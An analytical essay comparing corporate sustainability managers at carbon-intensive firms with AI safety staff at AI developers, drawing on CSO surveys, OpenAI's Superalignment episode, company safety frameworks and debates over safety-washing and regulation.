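# Corporate sustainability managers as an analogy for AI safety staff

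## Two jobs and the comparison between them

A corporate sustainability manager's formal job is to reduce the environmental or social harm that their company does. Banks and clothing brands employ such managers. So do carbon-intensive firms such as oil producers, power utilities, airlines, and makers of cement and chemicals, whose main products or processes emit large amounts of greenhouse gas. At a carbon-intensive firm, the manager tries to reduce a harm caused by the business itself, which the firm usually plans to expand.

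AI safety staff appear to be in much the same position. They work for AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and they research, test for or set policy on the dangers of those models while colleagues train stronger ones. Some people who worry about AI have made this comparison, mostly as a criticism. It can also be used to make predictions, because companies have employed sustainability managers for longer and have published a good deal about what happened.

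### The sustainability manager

Most of a corporate sustainability manager's work is collecting figures on energy, waste and emissions from the company's sites, publishing them once a year, drafting targets, answering investors and regulators, and trying to persuade the heads of operating divisions to pay for improvements. In some companies, a senior executive called the chief sustainability officer (CSO) oversees this work. The CSO may or may not belong to the top management team.

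The title of chief sustainability officer (CSO) has spread fast. *Staying the Course in an Era of Increased Regulation and Political Volatility* (2025), by Weinreb Group, a firm that recruits for the job, lists 215 CSOs at publicly traded US companies at the end of 2024, up from 183 in 2023 and 29 in 2011. The count includes only people with that exact title, so it misses companies whose head of sustainability is a vice-president or director. Some of the growth probably comes from companies renaming existing jobs.

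Weinreb Group also surveyed the people on its list, and about 70 replied, just under a third. Of those, 87% said they were spending more time on regulation and compliance than two years earlier, largely because the European Union had made detailed sustainability reporting compulsory and some US states, starting with California, had begun to follow. A fifth now reported to the legal department. When asked which attribute mattered most in the job, 60% chose being a "corporate chameleon", the firm's term for someone who can bring people with different interests into line. Dave Stangis, who ran sustainability at Intel and then at Campbell's Soup for more than a decade each, told the firm that ten years ago the job required technical skill in managing energy, waste and water, and that it now depends far more on persuading people and judging their reactions. People who answer a recruiter's survey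 are likely to be the more settled and committed members of the profession, so these figures probably reflect the views of those who have succeeded in it.

How much this work can do for the climate depends on which emissions the manager can influence. Companies classify their emissions using an accounting standard called the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. Scope 1 covers emissions from things the company owns or controls, such as furnaces, vehicles, gas flares and leaking wells. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam and heat it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in the value chain, both upstream, from making what the company buys, and downstream, from customers' use of what it sells.

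Weinreb Group glosses Scope 3 as "supply chain". That suits a shoe company, whose Scope 3 emissions come largely from its suppliers' factories, but it is misleading for an oil producer, because most of the emissions linked to an oil company come from customers burning the product. Suppose a producer accounts for 100 units of emissions, 10 from its own operations and purchased power and 90 from its customers. A sustainability manager who halves the 10 has done something remarkable, and the total falls to 95. If the company meanwhile sells 10% more oil, the total rises to 104.5. The manager has cut emissions intensity, the amount emitted per barrel produced, but absolute emissions, the total that warms the planet, have gone up. The savings from better insulation and lighting at head office would be too small to show in these figures.

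### AI safety staff

Safety work at an AI developer falls roughly into research, testing and policy. Alignment researchers look for ways to make a model do what people intend, and to keep it doing so once it can do things that people cannot easily check. Testers try to find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Policy staff write and apply the safety framework, the developer's published rules on the safeguards each danger requires before training or release.

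Meanwhile, the employer keeps training more capable models. 80,000 Hours advises people on careers that do good. Its *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) cites five recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI, all of which represented faster progress than the manager of its job board had expected.

Outsiders have trouble telling which jobs are safety jobs. In July 2024 a writer who posts as Raemon published *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two sites where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. In the discussion that followed, Raemon examined an OpenAI advertisement for an alignment researcher. OpenAI was looking for people who wanted powerful AI systems to stay under human control and who also wanted to use their engineering skills to push the frontier of what language models can do. Raemon thought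 there was a 60% chance that the job was closer to ordinary capabilities work (making models more powerful) with a token mention of alignment.

Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, read the same advertisement more favourably. He did not expect the team's declared purpose to be a straightforward lie. He was confident about the alignment team and about the Preparedness team, whose task was to track and prepare for catastrophic risks. He was less confident about a third team, Safety Systems, where he saw a danger of safety work blending into product work. He said he would change his mind about a team if it published no relevant safety research within something like a year, or if its stated goal shifted away from safety. A sustainability manager's results are easier to check, at least in principle, because emissions can be measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide, a unit that doesn't depend on who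 is counting.

### Tempered radicals

Meyerson and Scully (1995), in *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, define tempered radicals as people who are committed both to the organisation they work in and to a cause, community or set of ideas that differs fundamentally from the organisation's dominant culture and may conflict with it. Meyerson and Scully drew on interviews, conversations, archival reports and their own experience, so the paper describes the predicament and how people cope with it, but does not measure how often they succeed. *Tempered Radicalism*, their later briefing for practitioners, explains that "tempered" suggests both moderation and having a temper, and also recalls the tempering of metal, which is heated and then cooled to make it stronger.

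The hazard they stress is ambivalence. Being of two minds about one's employer for years is uncomfortable, and people look for a way out. Some leave, and others assimilate, resolving the conflict by giving up the cause. The authors think a person can hold the middle position, especially with allies, but that this takes continual effort.

The concept came out of the study of women and minorities in management. The briefing describes a marketing executive at a cosmetics company who objected to advertisements that showed Caribbean women as housekeepers and nannies, and a group of software engineers who got administrative assistants included in a team bonus. The executive and the engineers had been hired for other work and raised these issues at their own risk. Meyerson (2004) describes a case closer to sustainability, a woman who promoted fair trade from inside her company. A sustainability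 manager or an AI safety researcher, by contrast, is paid to work on the cause. The job comes with a budget and a right to raise the subject, but the employer writes the job description and can change it.

Sustainability managers still seem to feel conflicted. *'Activists in a Suit'* (2017), which analyzed 26 interviews with people in dedicated sustainability roles, found tensions between business and values and between being an insider and an outsider. But not all sustainability managers are radicals, even moderate ones. Half of the chief sustainability officers (CSOs) who answered Weinreb Group's survey had never held a sustainability post before, and at Extreme Networks, a networking company, the CSO is also the chief legal and administrative officer. Someone who took on the title along with two others may feel no such conflict.

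Raemon's account of who should work at OpenAI comes close to Meyerson and Scully's definition without using their term. Raemon thought such a person would need to get along with the company's staff and leadership while keeping their own moral and strategic compass, a skill too rare for a public job board to select for. A commenter on the LessWrong version described a friend who had worked at OpenAI and, after soul-searching, concluded that the work was good alignment work. Within months of quitting, the friend was aghast at concerns they had earlier dismissed. The story is second-hand and concerns one person, but it fits what Meyerson and Scully call assimilation, which is hard to notice in oneself.

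### Who has drawn the comparison

One blog essay makes the comparison satirically, imagining oil companies and environmental campaigners as a single "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Shell handle capabilities, Greenpeace and the Sierra Club handle safety, and everybody goes to the same parties. The essayist says AI safety actually works this way, with two of the largest safety teams inside OpenAI and DeepMind. The essayist still does not recommend a break, because a campaign of shaming would hurt the companies most capable of shame and might hand the lead to rivals who care less. Safety researchers could also lose their funding and their access to the newest models, and AI researchers in general could come to regard them as Texas oilmen regard environmentalists. The essay is about relations between a movement and an industry, and has little about the people inside Shell whose job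 is to cut its emissions.

In the job-board dispute, Raemon argued that OpenAI had been manipulative and reckless, that two waves of alignment researchers had already left, and that a careers organisation should stop sending it talent, even if a few well-prepared individuals might still do good there. Barnes replied that listing a job did not endorse the employer. The board had already narrowed its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. He thought these jobs worth filling even if the company was careless about the larger danger, since its models should still not leak to competitors. He held this view even assuming that safety staff would lack political power and come second to capabilities work, which concedes a good deal about the jobs he was advertising.

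A LessWrong commenter then asked whether 80,000 Hours would advertise a job as environmental manager at British Petroleum. When someone replied that this did not seem obviously absurd, the commenter explained the point. Cleaning up after spills and watching for excessive emissions are good things to do, but they help keep the company in business and in good standing with the public and regulators. Protecting people who live near a drilling site also does nothing about the oil's effect on the atmosphere. On this view, safety research on present-day models is similar. It deals with the faults of current products and makes them easier to sell, but it may not carry over to far more capable systems.

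The person who had answered agreed with all of these points but did not change their mind. They wrote that there were considerations on both sides, in oil as in AI, and that it was not obvious which were stronger. They guessed that recommending such jobs was bad policy in both cases. Since neither case was more clear-cut than the other, the comparison with oil had not made the AI question any easier.

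In July 2026, 80,000 Hours stopped listing senior and mid-career jobs in climate change, global health and animal welfare on its job board, because it now expects work on advanced AI to matter far more. An experienced environmental manager would no longer find the BP job there, for reasons unrelated to BP's conduct.

### The comparison as an argument

Set out in steps, the comparison comes to something like this:

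1. A sustainability manager at a carbon-intensive firm and a safety researcher at an AI developer hold similar positions, since each works to reduce a harm that grows with the employer's main business.
2. They face similar incentives, since the employer that profits from that business sets their pay, their budget and their prospects.
3. Similar positions and similar incentives tend to give similar results.
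4. So the results that sustainability managers have had at carbon-intensive firms are a fair guide to the results AI safety staff will have.

Step 1 requires an AI counterpart to carbon. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a general essay on the two problems, offers growing capability as a candidate. Drought, heat waves and rising seas all result from the level of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere, and the many harms people fear from AI likewise result from growing capability. If that is right, capability is to an AI developer roughly what barrels sold are to an oil company, and making today's chatbot better behaved is closer to fixing a leaking valve.

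The argument depends mostly on step 3. That step is false as a universal law, since two people can do the same job differently, but it is reasonable as a tendency. Specific differences can outweigh a tendency, though, and AI developers may differ from oil companies in ways that matter, such as how many of their founders said they feared the product. The same four steps would also support optimism about AI safety if sustainability managers had steadily reduced oil companies' emissions.

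An analogy is useful only when one of the two cases is better known. The commenter who found the oil case no clearer than the AI case may well be right about whether a conscientious person should take the job at BP, because the answer depends on who would have taken it otherwise and what the company would have done without that person. But the older profession does have a record of what happened to emissions, targets and budgets while people held such jobs.

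The evidence is thinnest on companies such as oil producers, which matter most to the comparison with AI developers. Many of the sustainability managers whom researchers have interviewed worked at banks, insurers and media companies. Weinreb Group's list includes some heavy emitters, such as Duke Energy, American Electric Power, Delta Air Lines and Dow, but also AIG, Allstate, Citi, eBay and Crocs. ExxonMobil, Chevron and ConocoPhillips are not on it, presumably because their sustainability heads have other titles. A bank can stop lending to coal mines and still be a bank, but an oil company that stopped selling oil would have to become another kind of company. An AI developer that stopped making its models more capable would face a similar difficulty. Findings from banks and insurers therefore probably overstate what a manager can do at an oil company and what a safety researcher can do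 at an AI developer.

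## Why companies create the post and what powers it carries

### What prompts the appointment

In Weinreb Group's *The 2026 Chief Sustainability Officer Report* (2026), the recruiter Ellen Weinreb recalls that chief executives created the earliest CSO posts and gave them to people they trusted. Campaign groups had begun to press companies in ways that were new to chief executives. Many chief executives saw sustainability as a version of something the company already did, such as public affairs or workplace health and safety, and the first teams concentrated on mission, vision and values. Robert Strand, a management scholar who studied sustainability posts in top management teams, wrote in 2014 that some companies created the post after a crisis had damaged their legitimacy, while others created it to pursue opportunities that nobody in the company was coordinating.

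Demand for chief sustainability officers (CSOs) seems to rise and fall with outside attention. Trellis' opinion column *CSOs and their evolving purpose and impact* cites a PwC count of 394 appointments in 2020 and 2021, when many large companies were announcing climate targets, compared with 414 in the previous eight years. The motives it lists include giving outsiders a senior person to deal with and responding to employees and campaigners who expect more than they used to.

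Companies have since become less keen on the post, especially in the United States. Weinreb Group found 193 CSOs at US-listed companies in July 2026, down from 216 eighteen months earlier, the first drop since it began counting. CSOs are leaving at about the same rate as before, but new appointees now make up 24% of the list, down from about 62%. Many companies seem to drop the post when its holder leaves. American Electric Power, AT&T and Boeing each had a CSO on the list at the end of 2024 but none on the July 2026 list.

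Some of these companies may have changed only the title. Nearly a quarter of CSOs told Weinreb Group in 2025 that they were softening their public statements, and a company that wants less attention might well drop a conspicuous job title and keep the work. Weinreb also warns against treating one decline as a trend.

### Rank, money and the missing veto

Few CSOs report directly to the chief executive. Of the 106 CSOs covered by Deloitte's *2026 Chief Sustainability Officer Benchmarking Survey Report*, 11% do, and only 18% belong to the executive team. The most common rank is vice-president. Weinreb Group puts the share reporting to the chief executive at 14%, down from a third in early 2025. One exception is Procter & Gamble, where the CSO is a core member of the executive team, according to Virginie Helias's interview for Sustainable Brands' *The CSO at an Inflection Point*. When she started,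 sustainability was part of research and development and had little to do with the business.

Deloitte also asked how much of the company's sustainability spending came from a budget that the CSO controlled. For 39% it was more than three-quarters, and for 35% it was less than a quarter. Control of that budget matters less than it might seem, because the largest sums usually lie outside it. When a sustainability measure needs building work or new equipment, about 70% of CSOs rely on the company's ordinary approval process for capital spending. A new kiln at a cement works, or equipment to capture leaking methane, therefore has to compete with every other project on the finance department's terms. On average, twice as many of the CSO's own staff work on reporting and disclosure as on developing sustainable products or services.

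None of these surveys reports that CSOs can veto an investment, and CSOs' descriptions of the job suggest that hardly any can. In Weinreb Group's 2026 survey, 55% named the ability to influence without authority as essential to their success, the most common answer. The Trellis column complains that the post carries "fewer sticks than carrots". In Deloitte's sample, though, 42% of CSOs said that executives' variable pay depended on sustainability progress. The effect of such a link depends on how much of the pay is tied to sustainability. A bonus based 5% on sustainability and 40% on production would not lead oil executives to pump less.

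Sustainable Brands surveyed 176 people in autumn 2025, including 47 chief sustainability officers (CSOs). Only a quarter said the CSO had significant influence over corporate strategy, though half of those who answered a question about performance said their company judged the CSO's success partly by financial results. Sustainable Brands concludes that some companies hold CSOs responsible for results without giving them the authority to achieve them. Most respondents came through networks of people who already care about sustainability, and such people may have a high standard for what counts as significant influence.

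Daniella Foster, who runs sustainability and public affairs at Bayer, told the same researchers that brilliant technical experts who cannot handle office politics either do not last or end up in a "technical or watchdog role". She meant this as a warning to people who want the job, though an outsider worried about emissions might assume the company had hired them to be watchdogs.

### The move towards the legal department

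The share of CSOs who report to the legal department rose from 3% in 2011 to 10% in 2023 and 23% by 2026, according to figures from Weinreb Group and ESG Dive, a trade news site. *Sustainability Moves In With Legal*, by the consultancy G&Institute, puts the share at 39%, but its survey, run with the law firm Ropes & Gray, covers only 35 companies. In Deloitte's survey, 52% of CSOs had put more money into compliance, legal or risk work in the past year because of European policy changes, and 40% had done so because of American ones. Some companies have combined sustainability with risk management. Suntory, the drinks company, put its CSO, Kim Marotta, in charge of risk management in January 2025, according to Changemakr Asia's *More chief sustainability officers are taking on risk management, survey finds*.

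Weinreb Group regards the loss of the direct line to the chief executive as a sign of maturity. In its view, the chief executive needs to be close by while a company sets up the function, which can later move to wherever it is most useful. There is some evidence for this. Renee Henze, CSO of the flavour and fragrance company IFF, reports to the general counsel, and she told Weinreb Group in 2025 that this gave her team more legal help while she kept regular contact with the chief executive and the board. In the 2026 survey, 42% of CSOs said that the number of sustainability staff outside their own team had grown, which is consistent with the function spreading through companies.

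Some of the reassuring figures are weaker than they look, though. According to Weinreb Group, 88% of CSOs said board engagement with sustainability had increased or stayed the same, but that would include CSOs whose boards had never taken any interest.

A legal department exists to keep the company within the law and out of court. Working there helps a sustainability manager when the law limits the harm itself. But much recent sustainability law requires disclosure, and an oil producer can comply with a disclosure rule by accurately reporting rising emissions. Lawyers may also make colleagues careful about what they write down, since an internal memo can become evidence. A manager who wants to argue that the company should produce less of its main product will probably find that harder from inside a legal department.

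### What the company gets back

Deloitte asked chief sustainability officers (CSOs) which levers they regularly used to create value for their companies. The most common answers were operational efficiency and regulatory risk, each chosen by 76%. Brand risk and recruiting and keeping staff followed, at 56% each. Half chose "regulation setting", which presumably means helping to shape rules before they take effect, and 45% chose protecting the company's licence to operate. CSOs have an incentive to stress these benefits to their employers, but a company can gain most of them without reducing its total emissions.

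In 1977, decades before companies began appointing CSOs, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. Adopting these structures brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the work improves. Meyer and Rowan called this ceremonial conformity. Where a structure would interfere with the work, the organisation keeps the two separate, so it has a policy, an office and an annual report while ordinary business goes on much as before. The people in the office may still work hard and believe in what they do, and everyone else can assume in good faith that they are handling the problem competently.

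If ceremonial conformity explains the CSO, companies should give the post things outsiders can see and withhold powers that would interfere with production. The surveys fit this fairly well, since CSOs commonly have a title, a published report and staff to write it, but only a minority sit on the executive team. However, the surveys would look much the same if companies were only obeying disclosure laws, which also require a report and people to write it. A ceremonial post may also gain influence over time, because its holder collects figures that a regulator, an investor or a later chief executive may use.

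### OpenAI's Superalignment team

AI safety researchers need computing power for their experiments much as sustainability managers need capital for new equipment. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, was a co-founder of the company, its chief scientist and a member of its board. Few chief sustainability officers have held such a senior position or been promised comparable resources.

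However, OpenAI had promised a share of a fixed amount of computing power, and it kept buying more. If its total had tripled, even the full 20% of the old amount would have been less than 7% of the new total.

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weak model supervised the training of a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received its promised share of computing power and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said that it was integrating the team's work more deeply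 into its research. Weinreb Group describes sustainability staff moving out of central teams in nearly the same terms.

In November 2023 Sutskever joined the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and he lost his board seat when Altman returned. His team would probably have lost influence after that whatever OpenAI's leaders thought of its research, so the promise may not have been mere ceremony, even though OpenAI got credit for it in 2023, before the spending was due. Still, the episode shows that a public promise and a leader on the board were not enough to secure a safety team's budget for even one year.

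### Who can stop a model

For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to cancelling an oil field is stopping a training run or a release. Developers' safety frameworks specify who makes that decision. Developers revise these frameworks often, so the date of each one matters.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviewed the evidence about a model's dangers and advised whether the safeguards were good enough. The chief executive or a designee made the decision, which the board could reverse. OpenAI had also said in 2024 that a board committee, chaired by a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist, could delay a release until the company addressed the committee's safety concerns.

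Anthropic's policy of October 2024 gave one officer something closer to a veto. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive both had to approve the training and deployment decisions that the policy covered. The officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, so the person who could refuse a model also had a large part in making it. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, internal councils, such as one on the safety of artificial general intelligence, decided whether to approve a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability.

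Ordinary safety staff at these companies supplied evidence to senior people, who made the decisions. They still had more power than most CSOs appear to have, because the frameworks required an assessment of the dangers before release. Nothing in the sustainability surveys suggests that an oil company has to hear from its CSO before it approves a new field. A tester whose report is required before a launch can delay the launch by taking the time to do the report properly, and can make it awkward for an executive to ignore the result, but cannot make the executive accept it.

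### The cover argument

Some critics say that a safety post is worse than ceremonial because it protects the company from rules that would do more good. Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, makes this case about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He believes that safety researchers cannot keep up while other engineers make the models larger and connect them to more things, and that safety techniques also help companies sell their models. He also believes that competition lets managers move people on to work they never signed up for. He accuses the companies of safety-washing, writing that looking serious about safety helps them recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers.

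The argument about safety-washing depends on a difference between how safe a developer is and how safe it looks. In the discussion below his post, Remmelt explained that AI developers need society's permission to continue, and that outsiders restrict only what they perceive to be dangerous. The philosopher Owen Cotton-Barratt summarised the claim back to him as saying that the work of safety teams raises a company's perceived safety much more than its actual safety, and Remmelt accepted the summary. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs:

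1. Safety staff make a developer look safer to politicians, customers and the public.
2. People who think a developer is safe press less hard for binding rules.
3. Those rules would have reduced the danger by more than the safety staff do.

If all of this is true, safety staff do harm on balance even when their research is good. But that conclusion depends on the size of the effects. Suppose a law would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and the reassurance safety teams provide makes the law 2 percentage points less likely to pass. That reassurance adds 0.2 percentage points to the expected risk, so safety staff must reduce the risk by more than 0.2 points to do good on balance. If the law would lower the risk by only 1 point, they must reduce it by more than 0.02 points.

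Remmelt hardly needs to estimate these sizes, because he thinks safety research on large general-purpose models can achieve almost nothing. He points out that makers of cars, planes and medical devices make them safe by designing each one for a specific use and setting, which AI companies do not want to do. Anyone who thinks the research achieves something has to ask how much harm the reassurance does.

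### Do voluntary measures reduce the demand for law?

Political scientists have tested whether companies' voluntary environmental programmes reduce demand for regulation, a question that also applies to AI safety teams. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017), a working paper that later appeared in the *American Political Science Review*, describes experiments in which voters, environmental activists and government officials learned about voluntary measures that companies had taken. Fairly modest measures made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry took part.

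One of the three explained the idea in an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019). Firms may go beyond what the law requires to show citizens, activists and politicians that they are dealing with a problem themselves, so that strict regulation looks unnecessary. He suggested that the circuit breakers stock exchanges use to halt trading may have had this effect.

A later attempt to repeat the result with ordinary members of the public mostly failed. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) summarises the work, in which researchers tested the case where the whole industry takes part and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than two points out of 100, a difference on the edge of statistical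 significance. The same researchers studied company action on neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. People who heard about the action tended to believe that the problem was already being fixed, and those who believed this supported regulation less. The action also encouraged another belief, which was associated with more support. The researchers concluded that voluntary efforts are unlikely to have a meaningful effect on what the public wants from government.

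This weakens the cover argument as a claim about public opinion. It is much weaker evidence about officials and activists, whom Malhotra and colleagues also tested and whom the later study, as summarised, did not. A few hundred legislators, their staff and the campaigners who brief them probably have more influence on an AI law than a two-point change in public opinion, and these people do hear from AI developers' policy staff. It is also easier to get nearly every company to take part in AI than in most industries, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. But the experiments tested reactions to things companies had done, and no participant read that a company had hired a safety team, so it remains an assumption that having safety staff makes a company look safe. That assumption could be wrong, because a company that employs people to study whether its product could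 kill everyone also draws attention to that possibility.

### The replies to Remmelt

Cotton-Barratt agreed that Remmelt's conclusion followed from his premise but doubted the premise. He thought partial methods of controlling AI systems might work long enough to get useful safety research out of those systems. He also questioned whether better safety work makes a company look safer. Politicians and investors can seldom tell a strong safety team from a weak one, he argued, so making the team worse would do little harm to the company's reputation. And a team that monitors dangerous capabilities well may produce findings that frighten outsiders in time for them to act. Remmelt replied that having such a team is excellent marketing, but conceded that the point about outsiders was fair and said he would think about it.

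Derek Shiller, another participant, asked whether Remmelt would prefer developers to spend less on safety. Remmelt answered that he would support employees who worked on narrowing what the systems are for. He would rather companies say openly that they are racing ahead than hire for nearly ceremonial jobs. Shiller agreed that a good researcher with other options should avoid a purely ceremonial job, but said it was not "remotely obvious" that safety research at big companies was ceremonial. He added that even someone in a ceremonial post can see what is going on, worry colleagues over lunch and leave a record of internal concerns, and will already be in place if the company's politics change.

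Shiller's doubt is reasonable, and the evidence above partly supports it. Superalignment published research, and the frameworks made assessments a formal step before release. But a team can do excellent research and still be ceremonial in Meyer and Rowan's sense if that research never changes what the company trains or releases, and a list of publications doesn't show whether it does.

A LessWrong commenter on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argued that if a worried researcher turns down a safety job, a less skilled and less worried one will take it, and the safety-washing will continue slightly less effectively. The commenter also thought that a worried engineer in an ordinary capabilities job might do more good than one in the safety department, because colleagues can easily dismiss an "AI safety person" who talks about extinction. Many sustainability managers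 would recognise that problem. In Sustainable Brands' survey, 82% of respondents said that being seen as a specialist was a main obstacle to a chief sustainability officer's promotion into general leadership.

Remmelt replied that it is a mistake to focus on a single person's choice. He argued that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations all stopped recommending these companies and said why, a whole community would see that the work needed restricting. He would prefer that less talented and less respectable people took the jobs. Focusing on the community makes his argument more consistent, since a public boycott by a whole field might do a lot of damage to a company's reputation, while one researcher adds almost nothing to it. It also turns career advice into a plan for collective action, which does no good unless many people join. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours was not persuaded and said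 that even non-safety jobs at AI developers could be the best step for some of its readers.

### When voluntary measures came before law

The history of sustainability reporting counts against the cover argument. By the early 2020s more than 98% of S&P 500 companies were publishing sustainability reports, and no law required most of those reports. If voluntary action by nearly a whole industry prevented regulation, this should have been enough. But in January 2023 the European Union's directive on sustainability reporting came into force, and it covered many American companies with European business. The directive mainly made compulsory the reporting that large companies already did, however, and it did not order oil companies to sell less oil.

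AI followed a similar sequence. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gave the White House voluntary commitments to test their models before release and to share information about risks. Nearly all the leading American developers had joined, and Malhotra and colleagues found that people stopped asking for law when participation was that broad. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The commitments did not prevent the order, and they may have shown its drafters what they could ask for. It is harder to say whether they reduced the urgency of passing a statute, which a new president could not have revoked alone.

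California came closer to enacting a law in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans and answer in court for some catastrophic harms. OpenAI opposed it and argued that regulation belonged at the federal level. Anthropic, after winning amendments, said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the governor, Gavin Newsom, to approve it, so some insiders were asking for the law that their presence supposedly makes less likely. Newsom vetoed the bill, partly on the grounds that rules aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, which applies the cover argument to regulation.

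A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, with Anthropic's support. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents. Safety staff had been writing such frameworks voluntarily since 2023, and without their work the legislature would have had little to refer to. The law lets each company decide most of what goes into its framework.

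## How sustainability managers argue for change at work

Few sustainability managers can order a change or veto an investment, so they have to persuade the people who can. Division heads, the finance department and the sales force have other targets to meet, and most of them haven't asked for advice about the climate. The measures a company considers depend largely on what its sustainability manager raises with these colleagues and what she leaves out.

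### Three identities

For *Hippies on the Third Floor* (2012), Christopher Wright, Daniel Nyberg and David Grant interviewed 36 sustainability managers and consultants who worked with large companies in Australia, chosen because they had taken a public position on climate change. The interviews covered people's work, careers and attitudes to the environment. Managers at these companies probably had more room to speak than most people in the job, so anything they felt unable to say would be even harder to say at a company that had made no commitment.

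Wright and colleagues describe three identities that their interviewees presented to different people. The green change agent wins colleagues over to environmental measures. The rational manager talks about costs, returns and risk, and treats environmental measures as ordinary good management. The committed activist has strong personal convictions about climate change and is readier to criticise business. One person could move between all three, speaking as a rational manager in a budget meeting and as a committed activist among friends. Some interviewees also described an event that had made them rethink their careers and look for a higher purpose.

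Choosing which true reasons to give to which audience is a normal part of persuasion, though it can look two-faced. If a new boiler will both save money and cut emissions, a manager who mentions only the savings to the finance director has not lied. The risk is that the finance director now supports the boiler because of the savings alone. If the price of gas halves before the company buys it, that reason is gone, and the manager has to start again with someone who has never heard about the emissions.

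### Climate science in a sales course

One of the managers in the 2012 study worked in insurance and wanted the company's salesmen to understand climate science. Many of them were sceptical, and a talk on global warming from the sustainability department would probably have confirmed their doubts about the department. She put the science into a course on how to sell more policies instead.

The method worked by teaching climate science in a sales course, as knowledge about the product. A salesman who doubts that humans are warming the planet will still listen to material that helps him sell insurance. People insure against floods, storms and bushfires, and a warming climate affects all three. The salesman can use the science without changing his politics or admitting that the environmentalists were right.

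She got an audience that would otherwise have stayed away. The company also had its own reasons to pay for the course, since sales training doesn't have to be justified to a finance department. She may have changed some minds too, because someone who has explained flood risk to fifty customers might find it harder to call climate change a hoax.

The framing left out the reason she cared. A salesman could finish the course knowing why a customer might want more cover and still have no reason to want lower emissions. A more dangerous climate helps sell insurance until the risk becomes too high to insure. The course required nothing of the insurer except more sales, and sales training is an awkward place to ask which coal mines an insurer covers or where it invests its premiums. Those decisions matter more to the climate than what the sales force believes.

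### Selling an issue

Management researchers call this issue selling, which means persuading senior managers to give attention and money to a concern. Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford set out the idea in *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993). Senior managers can attend to only a few of a company's issues, so people lower down compete for their attention. The seller decides how to describe the issue, whom to involve and whether to raise it formally or in private. She can also bundle it with something the company already wants, as the insurance manager did. Each attempt risks some of her reputation, because colleagues will remember if she wasted their time.

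*Individual Environmental Initiative* (Andersson and Bateman, 2000) compared successful and failed attempts to champion an environmental issue at work, using survey and interview data from 132 people in American businesses who had made such attempts. It divided championing into identifying an issue, packaging it and selling it. Successful champions did more scanning, which means watching for environmental developments that could affect the company. Success was also linked to how champions framed and presented their issues, and to their use of several influence tactics.

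For some of these behaviours, success also depended on the strength of the company's "environmental paradigm", roughly how far its shared outlook already favoured the environment. Managers at carbon-intensive firms have the most to change but may have the least sympathetic audience. A pitch that worked at a company already inclined to agree may fail at an oil producer, so advice drawn from successful cases may not apply there.

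The champions in the study volunteered and reported on their own efforts. People who had given up on environmental issues years earlier are unlikely to have taken part. The bigger limitation is that the study compared only things people had tried to get their companies to do, so it left out any measure that nobody dared to raise.

### The business case and what it leaves out

The business case is the argument that an environmental measure pays. It is the rational manager's main tool, and many sustainability managers like using it as well as finding it useful. *‘Activists in a Suit’* draws on interviews with 26 managers in Italy in 2014. One said her biggest aspiration was to find the business case. Another said he had never been good at talking about ethics and preferred concrete actions that helped the company create value. A minority of the managers put values first.

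An invented example shows which measures a business case supports. Suppose a cement works emits 800,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and its owner approves only investments that pay for themselves within three years. Fixing leaks in the compressed-air system costs $200,000, saves $200,000 a year and cuts annual emissions by 1,000 tonnes. Recovering waste heat costs $10 million, saves $4 million a year and cuts emissions by 20,000 tonnes. The owner would approve both. Capturing carbon dioxide from the kiln would cut emissions by 500,000 tonnes, but the owner would reject it because it costs $300 million to build and $25 million a year to run, and saves nothing.

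The manager who gets the first two approved has done her job well, but she has cut the plant's emissions by only 21,000 tonnes, about 2.6%. A 5% rise in output would more than cancel the cut.

The manager would probably never propose the capture plant. She knows the three-year rule as well as the finance director does, and proposing something that breaks it by such a margin would damage the credibility she needs for the heat recovery. Outsiders therefore can't easily see how much the business case rules out. If she has ten ideas, proposes the four that meet the rule and wins approval for three, the company can truthfully report that it accepts 75% of its sustainability manager's proposals, though it has adopted only 30% of her ideas, and probably the smaller ones.

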